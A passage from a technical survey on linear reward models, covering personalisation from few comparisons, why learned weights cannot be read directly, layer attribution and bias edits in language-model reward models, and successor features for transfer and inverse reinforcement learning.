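where M again measures how many reward functions the model can express. (This leaves out logarithms of δ and constants, including one for how well the comparisons cover a good policy.) The error in the shared features, represented by the first term, depends on the total number of comparisons by all the raters. The second term is the error in the new user's own weights.

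A fixed set of raters can make the error vanish by answering more questions in Park and colleagues' analysis but not in Barreto and colleagues', because the two make different assumptions. Barreto and colleagues' bound allows new people to differ from the raters in any way, so only more raters can show what the population is like. Park and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences are combinations of the same k features and that the raters already cover all of them. A new person can then differ from the raters only in how they weight those features.

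If the shared features are a linear function of the embedding, log M is about dk + Nk, and with very many raters the bound approaches k²/n. Fitting a separate head on the full embedding gives about d/n. For d = 4,096 and k = 32, the proven improvement is therefore a factor of 4. Park and colleagues also show that no method can do better than k/n in the worst case, which leaves room for an improvement of up to a factor of 128. With 32 features and 30 comparisons, even k/n is above 1, so the theory does not explain why 30 comparisons worked so well for the simulated users.

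Park and colleagues tested the approach on the five human annotators with the most comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Each contributed 5,373 comparisons for training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, individual weights predicted their choices significantly better than a pooled model if the upper 30% of the backbone's layers were trainable. Freezing the whole backbone gave worse results. The same five people supplied the test data, so the experiment does not show how well the features would work for other people.

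Barreto and colleagues included a version of this method among their baselines, and it scored only 52% to 55% with ten comparisons per user. They describe it as having to learn the small shared network and all users' weights at the same time. But Park and colleagues also give an algorithm for new users that freezes the shared features and fits only w, as the reward-feature model does, and the low scores do not apply to it.

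### People whose criterion is missing

All these designs can represent a new person only if the learned features span what that person cares about. Suppose φ encodes an answer's length but not whether it cites sources. A new user gives length a weight of 1 and citations a weight of 2. In each comparison, one answer is longer and one has citations, independently of each other, and both differences have size 1. A model with both features would predict this user's choices 84% of the time. With length alone, accuracy cannot exceed 61% however many comparisons are collected, and the fitted weight on length converges to 0.45 instead of 1.

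Barreto and colleagues write that their model can adapt to people whose preferences the training data do not reflect. Their 500 new users had new combinations of the same 13 properties, so the experiment supports this claim only for new weights. In a further test, the raters and the new users came from different distributions. Accuracy fell, though much less than for the pooled model, but everyone's preferences still depended on the same 13 properties. The test with held-out reward models is closer to a test of the full claim, since a reward model may respond to something that the others ignore. For the general case, Barreto and colleagues argue that criteria common to many raters should also matter to other people. That is reasonable for common criteria but offers little to someone with an unusual one. They also suggest adding hand-written features, for example for safety or factuality,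 which helps if somebody knows what is missing.

Shenfeld and colleagues support their assumption that preferences have few dimensions by citing a study that found five factors in people's taste in music. It is an open question whether preferences across everything people ask of a language model also have few dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that most available datasets lack the overlapping judgements needed to find out, and they hope to see such data collected in future work.

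Some preferences that appear to be outside the span of the shared features are actually inside it. For example, a weight on length alone cannot express a preference for answers of a medium length t, because it always favours one extreme. But if the shared features include both length and its square, the weights (2t, −1) represent this preference exactly for any t. This is because the reward −(length − t)² equals 2t · length − length² − t², and the last term cancels when two answers are compared.

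A user who cares about something the features leave out looks much like one who chooses carelessly, since the model predicts both users' choices badly. Repeating some questions would help distinguish them. The user who cares about citations would give the same answer twice about 76% of the time, assuming they don't remember their first answer. A user who really had a weight of 0.45 on length and no other preferences would do so only 52% of the time.

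## Whether the weights can still be read

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, a designer could read a positive weight on collisions as a liking for them, because the feature had a name and ran from 0 to 1. The entries of a language model's embedding have no names. Even a designer who found out what they stand for could not read the weights in the same way, because the size and sign of a single weight depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

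### The same reward with different weights

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every embedding φ by Aφ, and replace w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀw) · (Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w · φ

so every response keeps its old score. Let w = (1, 1) and A = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1. The weights become (0.1, 10). A response with φ = (2, 3) used to score 2 + 3 = 5. Its embedding is now (20, 0.3), and its score is 0.1 · 20 + 10 · 0.3, which is again 5. The first weight vector suggests that the two features matter equally, and the second that one matters a hundred times as much as the other.

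Hand-written features have a mild form of this problem. A weight on distance changes when the designer switches from metres to kilometres, but the designer knows the unit and can allow for it. With learned features, A can mix features as well as rescale them, and dividing each feature by its standard deviation corrects only for the rescaling. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes w = (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), so that only one feature seems to matter. For any two non-zero weight vectors, some A turns one into the other.

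*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) described this freedom for vectors that represent single words. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a version for embeddings that feed a prediction layer, and recommends interpreting predictions and structural relationships instead of coordinates. A scalar reward leaves more freedom than a prediction with many outputs. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that if two models give the same probabilities for every output, and their embeddings vary enough, then some A and A⁻ᵀ connect them. Two reward models with identical scores need not be related that closely. For example, one could have an embedding of 4,096 numbers, while the other's embedding contains only the score.

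This is a different ambiguity from the one that Ng and Russell studied, in which different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Here there is one reward function written in two ways. No data could favour either version, and no policy would behave differently. The only people at risk are those who try to interpret w. (Shenfeld and colleagues met the same freedom when they fitted shared features and user weights together.)

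The guarantees for a frozen embedding largely still hold, because they don't require reading individual weights. The value w · μ is the same in all coordinates. The penalty √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy is also the same when λ is zero, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the A's cancel.

### Splitting the score by layer

Another quantity that doesn't depend on the coordinates is the part of the score that comes from each layer of the backbone. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a running vector for each token. Every layer adds two vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The final hidden state is the sum of all these additions, so a linear head splits the score exactly:

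r = w · h₀ + Σ (w · a_ℓ + w · m_ℓ) + b

Here h₀ is the vector that enters the first layer, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the vectors added by the attention and the MLP of layer ℓ. With 32 layers, this gives 64 contributions besides h₀ and b. A head with a non-linear layer would not allow this split.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library built around this equation. Transformers usually normalise the running vector just before the head, dividing it by a measure of its size, and Nadaf treats this step as part of w. That works for one response at a time, but the divisor depends on all the layers together and differs between responses, so the breakdown of the difference between two responses is only approximate.

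Nadaf applied the library to two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses each. For every pair, the library multiplies w by the running vector after each layer and records the layer at which the gap between the preferred and rejected response first reaches half its final size. The table gives the average depth of that layer as a fraction of the network.

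| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

In Skywork, the preference appears along w very late. Earlier layers may already hold information about which response is better, but in directions orthogonal to w, where this measurement cannot detect it until a late layer copies it into the direction of w.

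The ArmoRM figures are harder to interpret because ArmoRM's gate changes w from prompt to prompt, but Nadaf uses the plain average of its 19 linear heads. ArmoRM's depths also vary much more from pair to pair than Skywork's. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple objectives, but ignoring the gate could produce the same variation.

The largest contributions also come from late layers. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

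### Why an exact split is not a causal explanation

One can test whether the last few MLPs decide the score by running the reward model on the preferred response, replacing one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and measuring how far the score falls. A survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), calls interventions of this general kind the gold standard for finding which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

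Nadaf ranked all 64 components by their contribution and by the effect of replacing them. The mean correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but replacing them had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP lowered the score by 30.31.

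A small example shows how an exact split can give such a ranking. Suppose that a network has three components.

1. The first detects whether a response cites a source. If so, it sets a signal a = 1 in a direction at right angles to w.
2. The second reads the signal and adds 5a along w.
3. The third is a backup. It adds 5a minus whatever the second component added.

A response that cites a source scores 5, and three components contribute 0, 5 and 0 to that score. Disabling the first component drops the score to 0. Disabling the second leaves it at 5 because the third compensates, and disabling the third also leaves it at 5. The effects are therefore 5, 0 and 0. The contributions correctly add up to the score and show which component directly produced it, but they don't show which components the score depended on.

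Redundancy, which Nadaf also uses to explain the small effects of late MLPs, cannot explain the last MLP's small effect, because no later layer can compensate for it. The cause may be how the library swaps outputs. Two responses usually differ in length, and the library copies only the token positions that both have. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original values, and the head reads only that token. Replacing the last MLP's output then cannot change the score.

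The figure of 30.31 is also odd. If the swap only made the preferred response look like the rejected one, the score should fall by roughly the gap between their scores, which averages 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. The mixture of two texts probably put the network into a state that no real text produces.

The comparison also used very little data, with only one pair of each of three kinds in each model, because a full set of replacements takes about half an hour, and the study has a single author. The argument that contributions need not be causes doesn't depend on an experiment, but Nadaf's correlations are weak evidence of how poorly contributions reflect causes in practice.

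### Concept directions

Another way to read w is to compare it with directions whose meaning is known. The difference between the embeddings of texts that show a quality and those of texts that lack it gives a direction v for that quality. Nadaf did this for six concepts. In Skywork, the direction for "agreement" had a cosine of 0.34 with w. This is unlikely to be chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. In ArmoRM, no concept direction had a cosine with w above 0.08.

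Nadaf then added multiples of each direction to the running vector and measured the change in reward. For agreement, the result was a straight line with a slope of 1.002, which Nadaf takes as a strong signal that the network represents the concept linearly. But a linear head produces a straight line for any direction, because adding αv just before the head changes the score by α(w · v). The slope is therefore w · v, which is proportional to the cosine if all the v have the same length. In the Skywork results, slope divided by cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, so the lines add almost no information beyond the cosines.

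The cosines also depend on the coordinates. For weights w = (1, 1) and a direction v = (1, 0), the cosine is 0.71. Changing coordinates with A = diag(10, 0.1) turns v into (10, 0) and w into (0.1, 10), which lowers the cosine to 0.01 but leaves w · v at 1. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes this point about cosine similarity in general.

Another reason to doubt the labels is that "confidence" and "hedging" should be near opposites, yet both have positive cosines with w (0.26 and 0.25). Perhaps all six directions reflect the same other difference between the two sets of texts. In Nadaf's separate tests with pairs of texts, Skywork also gave lower scores to the confident and the sycophantic versions, the opposite of what the directions for confidence and agreement suggest. But those tests used only two pairs for each of these biases and at most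 three for any other, so they can't settle the matter either.

### Features with names

ArmoRM and similar models replace the embedding's coordinates with a short list of named features learned from labelled data. People or language models rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness or verbosity, and a linear head learns to predict each rating. The heads' scores become the features, and their coefficients can be interpreted because each score stays the same whatever coordinates are used for the embedding. How far one can trust a feature's name depends on how well its head predicts new ratings, and on whether the raters themselves confused helpfulness with, say, length. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that such ratings are expensive and vary between raters, and that each head is as opaque as before.

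Their alternative, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of many directions, h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ, with most of the zᵢ equal to zero. Sparsity restricts the choice of coordinates, because mixing the features with some matrix A would usually make many more of the zᵢ non-zero. Setting the length of every dᵢ to 1 fixes the scale of each zᵢ. Neither condition ensures that a feature matches a human concept, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

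The autoencoder is first trained on the middle layer of a language model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary text. The later layers are then discarded and a linear head is placed directly on the features, so the reward is r = Σ wᵢzᵢ. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The autoencoder stays frozen while the head learns from comparisons, but the layers below it are also trained, so a feature's meaning may change during training.

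GPT-4o labels each feature by reading texts that activate it and writing a description. The feature labelled "Harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088, and the one labelled "Ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.00071. Both signs are plausible, but one of the three texts printed for the second feature is an offer to answer any other questions, so that feature may partly respond to polite closing phrases. Zhang and colleagues support the labels with examples like these and don't test whether a label predicts which new texts will activate the feature.

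To test an edit, they picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the responses in another dataset, RewardBench 2. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while those of all other responses, including the rejected ones to the same prompts, hardly moved. With a linear head, the edit can only affect responses for which the feature is active, so the experiment confirms that this feature is active mainly where its label suggests. They didn't train a policy on the edited reward, so the experiment doesn't show how one would behave.

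Readable features did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Replacing the autoencoder with an untrained random layer lowered the score to 68.4.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, change the embedding and leave w alone. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text, and found the ten autoencoder features that responded most consistently to the formatting. Setting these features to zero raised the accuracy of six reward models by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style. The autoencoders came from the original language model, and beyond layer 9 they reconstructed the reward models' hidden states poorly, apparently because training on preferences had changed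 the later layers too much. Feature labels from a language model may therefore be unreliable in a reward model built on it.

### Editing the weight vector

Suppose we know a direction p, of length 1, that corresponds to an unwanted quality. Removing it from every embedding gives the score

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

so it has the same effect as subtracting a multiple of p from w once. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used this operation on five reward models. For length, they took correct answers to school mathematics problems, had a language model make them wordier, and subtracted the mean embedding of the short versions from that of the long ones.

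The edit changed scores in the expected direction, even though the reward models had opposite faults. An older model, based on DeBERTa, favoured long answers, and the correlation between its scores and response length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models scored wordy correct answers too low, and for one of these the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

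Removing a direction completely can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence each reward model favoured and the correctness of the answer. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged.

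Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, choose the direction differently, by training an autoencoder that reserves one coordinate z for each of several named qualities, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They use measured differences, such as word counts, and deliberate rewrites to tie each coordinate to its quality. On new data, the correlation between a coordinate and its quality averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching feature for each quality in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Even a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, so the names describe the coordinates only approximately.

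The edit uses the covariance C between the embedding and z. The covariance between the score and z is w · C, so subtracting enough of C from w to make this product zero leaves the score uncorrelated with z on the data used. Edits along C raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, while edits along d, the direction the autoencoder itself assigns to the feature, raised it by only about half a point each. This is probably because removing d cancels only what one feature adds directly, and many other features also vary with response length. Reading w · d as the importance of a feature, as Nadaf proposes, would therefore badly underestimate how much the score depends on length.

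Combining several edits raised the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. These benchmarks focus on cases where style and quality conflict, so they favour any method that weakens the influence of style. On the second benchmark, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the level of random guessing. The edits mainly stopped the reward models from preferring the wrong response, and did not enable them to identify the right one.

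Nadaf had left open whether an edit to the head would carry over to a policy trained on it. Liu and colleagues tested this with one reward model and two small language models. Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 274 to 331 words during training with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one. Llama-3.2-3B's responses grew from 301 to 318 words with the original reward and shrank to 291 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses and found less padding and sycophancy under the edited reward for both models, and quality was the same or slightly better. So the edit changed behaviour as predicted, at least for qualities named in advance.

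The two groups' results seem to conflict on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Editing w could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. Liu and colleagues measured how often responses were sycophantic but not what happened to justified agreement, so both results may be correct. If the embedding represents justified and unjustified agreement along the same direction, no edit to w can separate them.

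## Successor features: the same decomposition with learned features and long horizons

Editing a weight vector changes a reward model's scores, but a policy trained on the old scores doesn't change until it is retrained. For an agent that acts over many steps, such as a robot, retraining takes most of the compute. Successor features make some of it unnecessary. They are the average discounted total of each feature that a policy will collect from a given state onward. Their dot product with a new weight vector gives the policy's value under that vector.

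### From a linear reward to a linear value

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose environment stays the same while its reward changes. The reward for going from state s to state s′ through action a is φ(s, a, s′) · w. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the features of the successive steps. Then

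Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector ψ(s, a) contains the successor features. The derivation is the same as Abbeel and Ng's for w · μ, except that the first state and action are fixed. Averaging ψ over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives μ.

The idea goes back to Peter Dayan, who in 1993 proposed describing a state by how often a policy will visit every other state afterwards. Barreto and colleagues recover essentially this description by giving φ one entry for each possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise. With other features, ψ can be much shorter and also works when the states are continuous.

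Successor features satisfy the same kind of recursion as values do:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′))]

Any standard method for learning values can learn ψ one entry at a time, using the matching feature in place of the reward. The weights come from a regression of observed rewards on features. If only the reward changes, just that regression needs repeating.

### Comparing policies without new training

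Let γ = 0.5. From the same state, policy A meets the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) before the episode ends, and policy B meets (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0). The second step counts half and the third a quarter, so

ψ_A = (1, 0.5 + 0.25) = (1, 0.75)

ψ_B = (0.5 + 0.25, 1) = (0.75, 1)

| Weights | Value of A | Value of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | B |
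| (1, −1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | A |

Comparing the two policies under the third reward required no training, even if neither had encountered it. But the dot products only rank policies that have already been evaluated. Another policy that met (1, 0) on all three steps would have ψ = (1.75, 0) and easily beat A under the first and third rewards.

### Generalised policy improvement

Generalised policy improvement lets an agent use all its stored policies instead of following just one. At each step, the agent computes ψ · w for every stored policy and every action, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one in every state. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

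For example, suppose one stored policy fetches a red block and stops, and another fetches a blue block and stops. The red block is one step away, and the blue one is two steps away from both the start and the red block. With γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for each block, the red policy is worth 1 and the blue policy 0.5. The agent therefore fetches the red block first. The red policy is then worth nothing, so the agent follows the blue one and collects another 0.25, discounted from the start. Its total of 1.25 is more than either stored policy earns alone.

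How far this falls short of the best possible policy depends on the features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, give a bound that also covers rewards outside the span:

‖Q* − Q‖∞ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (‖r − r_i‖∞ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖∞ + ε)

Here Q* is the best achievable value under the true reward r, and Q is the value of the agent's policy. r_i is the reward in the span closest to r, the r_j are the rewards for which the stored policies are optimal, and ‖ · ‖∞ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions.

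The first term in the brackets is the error from the part of the reward outside the features' span. As in Abbeel and Ng's setting, this error adds up over a run and counts twice when the agent compares two policies. With γ = 0.5, a residual of 0.1 per step can make each policy's value wrong by 0.2, so the agent can choose a policy that is worse by 0.4, which matches the bound.

The second term can be large even for a reward exactly in the span. Suppose every step has features (1, 0) or (0, 1), the agent continues forever, and it has stored optimal policies for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the new weights (1, −1), the nearer stored reward, given by (1, 0), differs by up to 1 per step, so with γ = 0.5 the bound is 4. All values under the new reward lie between −2 and 2, so any policy satisfies the bound. In practice, transfer can work much better than the bound guarantees. In a three-dimensional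 environment with first-person image observations, Barreto and colleagues report very good policies on unseen tasks almost instantly.

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) replaces the list of stored policies with the set of all feature totals that any policy can achieve. The set is convex because choosing between two policies at random gives the average of their totals. Its corners are the totals of policies that are optimal for some w, and mixing these policies can match an expert's μ, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Having this set would eliminate the second term of the bound. But Brantley and colleagues can compute it only for small, fully known environments, and they say their implementation does not scale.

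### Where the features come from

The guarantees so far assume that φ is given. Barreto and colleagues first suggested learning it by predicting rewards, fitting a shared φ and a separate w for each of several base tasks, much as reward-feature models do for individual raters. In 2018 they simplified this by using the rewards of the base tasks as the features. If those rewards are r = Wφ and enough of the tasks are independent to invert the relation, then φ is a linear function of r, so every reward that is linear in φ is also a weighted sum of the base rewards. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary value function for one base task, which existing deep reinforcement learning methods can learn.

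A designer can therefore check in advance which tasks are in the span. If the base tasks reward picking up red blocks and picking up blue blocks, then avoiding red blocks is in the span, with a weight of −1 on the red-block reward. Picking up green blocks is outside it, and so is picking up a red block only after a blue one.

Self-supervised methods train φ without rewards, on tasks much like those in Bayesian REX: predicting the next state (forward prediction), identifying the action between two states (inverse prediction), reconstructing the state (an autoencoder), or making the distance between two embeddings match the number of steps between their states (Hilbert representations).

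The choice affects which information φ contains. Inverse prediction doesn't train the network to encode anything the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, so a reward that depends on the weather may fall outside the span. φ can also contain information in a form that a weight vector cannot use. If φ contains only a pendulum's angle θ, measured from upright, a neural network can compute the pendulum's position from φ. But no w makes w · θ highest only when the pendulum is upright, because a linear function of θ is always highest at an end of its range. Good prediction through a nonlinear network is therefore weak evidence that a given reward lies in the span.

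Forward–backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, take their features from the environment's long-run dynamics. Two networks F and B learn to make F(s, a, z) · B(s′) approximate how often a policy will visit s′ in the discounted future, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The vector z selects the policy. The value of that policy is the reward in each state times the number of visits to it, added up over states, so

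Q(s, a) ≈ E[r(s′) F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] = F(s, a, z) · E[r(s′)B(s′)]

where the expectation runs over the training data. If z is set to E[r(s′)B(s′)], the value is F · z, and training covers many values of z in advance so that the matching policy is ready. F plays the part of ψ, and z that of w.

Designers don't have to list base tasks here, but a reward still affects the policy only through the vector z, so two rewards with the same z lead to the same policy. Unless the vectors have about as many entries as there are states, some differences between rewards are lost, probably fine ones such as a reward in one small area.

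### Successor Feature Matching

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) applies successor features to Abbeel and Ng's original problem, learning from a demonstration without a given reward. Most recent methods treat this problem as a game in which one network is trained to find a reward that separates the expert from the learner, and the learner is then trained to earn that reward. This training takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

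With a linear reward, the first player has nothing to search for. Among all weight vectors of length at most B, the one that favours the expert over the learner most strongly is

w = B(μ_E − μ)/‖μ_E − μ‖

With B = 1, this gives (0.6, −0.8) for the imperfect apprentice in the driving example, the same worst case as before.

The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and store what happens.
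2. Update the network for ψ using the recursion above.
3. Estimate μ_E from the demonstration and μ from ψ, and set w = μ_E − μ.
4. Change the policy slightly so that ψ · w rises.
5. Update φ.

Abbeel and Ng compared the expert with every earlier policy and solved a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new w. Here w is μ_E − μ for the current policy alone, and the policy takes one small step before w changes again. Raising w · μ with w held fixed is gradient descent on ½‖μ_E − μ‖², because the gradient of that expression is −(μ_E − μ) times the gradient of μ. Since w is only the learner's remaining error, it shrinks towards zero as the learner improves, and it is an even poorer guide to what the expert values than Abbeel and Ng's weights were.

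If φ depends only on states, the method doesn't need the expert's actions. That would allow learning from video or motion capture, though the experiments use simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. The ten tasks involve three kinds of body: a cheetah that runs or walks, a quadruped that jumps, runs, stands or walks, and a two-legged walker that flips, runs, stands or walks. The learner sees one demonstration from a trained agent and practises for a million steps. The table shows the average return over the tasks for each body, out of a maximum of 1,000, with ten runs per task.

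| Method | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Feature Matching | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| GAIfO | 831 | 564 | 709 | 676 |
| Moment matching | 839 | 630 | 511 | 624 |
| OPOLO | 833 | 315 | 801 | 613 |
| Behaviour cloning | 224 | 168 | 67 | 139 |
| IQ-Learn | 4 | 240 | 63 | 122 |

GAIfO, moment matching and OPOLO are adversarial methods that use only states. Behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn also use the expert's actions, but still do very badly with one demonstration. Successor Feature Matching has the highest return on six of the ten tasks, and most of its lead comes from the quadruped. It also depends less on the underlying reinforcement learning method. With an older, weaker one, its average falls only to 793, while GAIfO falls to 562 and moment matching to 420. Jain and colleagues wrote their own versions of these two baselines, so other implementations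 might do somewhat better.

### What a small gap in learned features guarantees

Abbeel and Ng's bound also holds for a learned φ once training has fixed it. If two policies' expected discounted feature sums differ by at most ε, and the reward weights have length at most B, then the policies' expected returns differ by at most Bε. This requires the reward to be a linear combination of the features, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is generally impossible to ensure without privileged information. They argue that features which distinguish many different behaviours will be rich enough to represent the reward, and they regard their results as confirmation.

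The results support this for the ten rewards tested. They are weaker evidence about anything else the expert might have been optimizing for, such as avoiding strain on its joints, because the benchmark's rewards would not measure it.

The gap is an estimate. Suppose the learner measures a gap of 0.1, but its estimate of μ_E is off by 0.3 and its estimate of μ by 0.2. The true gap could be as large as 0.6, so for B = 1 the loss could be 0.6 rather than 0.1. A single demonstration would give a poor estimate of μ_E if the expert's behaviour varied a lot. The simulator here is deterministic, so demonstrations by one expert differ mainly because of their starting states, which helps explain why one was enough.

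Estimating μ is harder, because it concerns the starting states and most stored data come from later ones. Jain and colleagues prove that

μ = E[ψ̄(s) − γψ̄(s′)]/(1 − γ)

where ψ̄(s) averages ψ(s, a) over the policy's actions, and the expectation runs over stored steps from s to s′. With γ = 0.99, the division multiplies by 100 any error in ψ̄(s) that ψ̄(s′) doesn't share, although random errors tend to cancel when averaged over many steps.

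The proof also assumes that stored steps are drawn from the discounted distribution, which favours early steps, but software usually draws them with equal probability. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the formula would then give roughly the average of ψ̄ over all visited states. For steady behaviour such as running, this average is probably similar to the value at the start, but it isn't the quantity in the bound.

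Step 5 is also a problem because φ changes throughout training, so estimates of μ_E and ψ made a little earlier refer to slightly different features. Freezing φ at the end of training and measuring both policies again would restore the conditions of the proof.

### Collapsed and uninformative features

If φ is constant, which is the worst case, every policy has the same feature expectations, so the measured gap is zero and gives the learner no signal to change its policy. The bound still holds, but only for rewards that are the same in every state, under which all policies are equally good. A small gap is therefore informative only if other policies would have produced a large one.

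Some training methods actively invite this. The recursion for ψ holds perfectly if φ and ψ are both zero, so a network that trains both on the recursion alone can collapse. Forward prediction prevents a complete collapse, because the network cannot predict the next state from a constant. Jain and colleagues also rescale every embedding to length 1, which rules out shrinking towards zero, though not pointing every embedding in the same direction. They compared six kinds of feature:

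| Features | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | 797 | 793 | 834 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 |
| Autoencoder | 762 | 639 | 747 |
| Random network | 654 | 605 | 452 |
| Inverse prediction | 765 | 155 | 850 |
| Hilbert representations | 681 | 210 | 786 |

Inverse prediction performs best on the walker but worst on the quadruped, where it does far worse than an untrained network with random weights. Jain and colleagues suspect that inverse prediction is hard to learn for the quadruped, and that Hilbert representations do poorly because the data keep changing as the policy learns. The low scores could come from a poor span, features that changed too much, or bad estimates of ψ, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

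The adversarial features maximise the distance between the learner's average embedding and the expert's, which directly counters collapse. But they bring back some of the instability the method was meant to avoid, and they needed extra tricks during training.

The main comparison uses forward prediction, which gave the highest true reward on these same ten tasks. Someone with only a demonstration could not have chosen it that way. The overall average would have been 731 with adversarial features and 707 with an autoencoder, both still above GAIfO's 676. With any of the other three feature types, it would have been about 535 to 555, below all three adversarial baselines.

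### Learning the features from earlier tasks

If predicting states is an unreliable way to get the right span, one can instead learn φ from rewards that resemble the expert's. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) first trains an agent on several tasks with known rewards. The agent learns φ and ψ, which are shared across tasks, and a weight vector for each task. The TD loss, which enforces the recursion, doesn't update φ, so φ learns only from the rewards. This makes training more stable and rules out the collapsed solution, because a constant φ could not predict rewards that vary.

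The agent then observes a new demonstrator but never sees its reward. The algorithm initializes the demonstrator's weights w to the average over the training tasks. As in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator is assumed to take each action with probability proportional to exp(ψ(s, a) · w). The algorithm adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions likely, keeping φ fixed and ψ consistent with it. This yields both a reward, φ · w, and a policy.

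The three test environments are a grid with coloured fruit and two driving simulators, a highway and a roundabout. In the fruit grid, each training task rewarded one type of fruit, while the demonstrator preferred red 80% of the time and orange 20%. Abdulhai and colleagues report outperforming all their baselines with less than a third of the demonstrations. On the highway, the learner kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn.

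The absolute results are more modest. In the fruit task, the demonstrator earned 40, and the learner still earned 15 less after 10,000 demonstrations. A version without pre-training matched or beat the three baselines in that task and on the highway, so some of the advantage there comes from the rest of the method. Pre-training mattered most on the roundabout.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that their method predicted the demonstrator's true rewards more accurately than the baselines did. Behaviour alone cannot determine a reward's scale or zero point, so much of this accuracy must come from the rewards seen in pre-training. It also helps that a mixed preference for red and orange fruit is a weighted sum of the training rewards. Abdulhai and colleagues state as a limitation that somebody must design training tasks relevant to the demonstrations, which is an indirect way of choosing the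 span by hand.

### Learning the features from other agents

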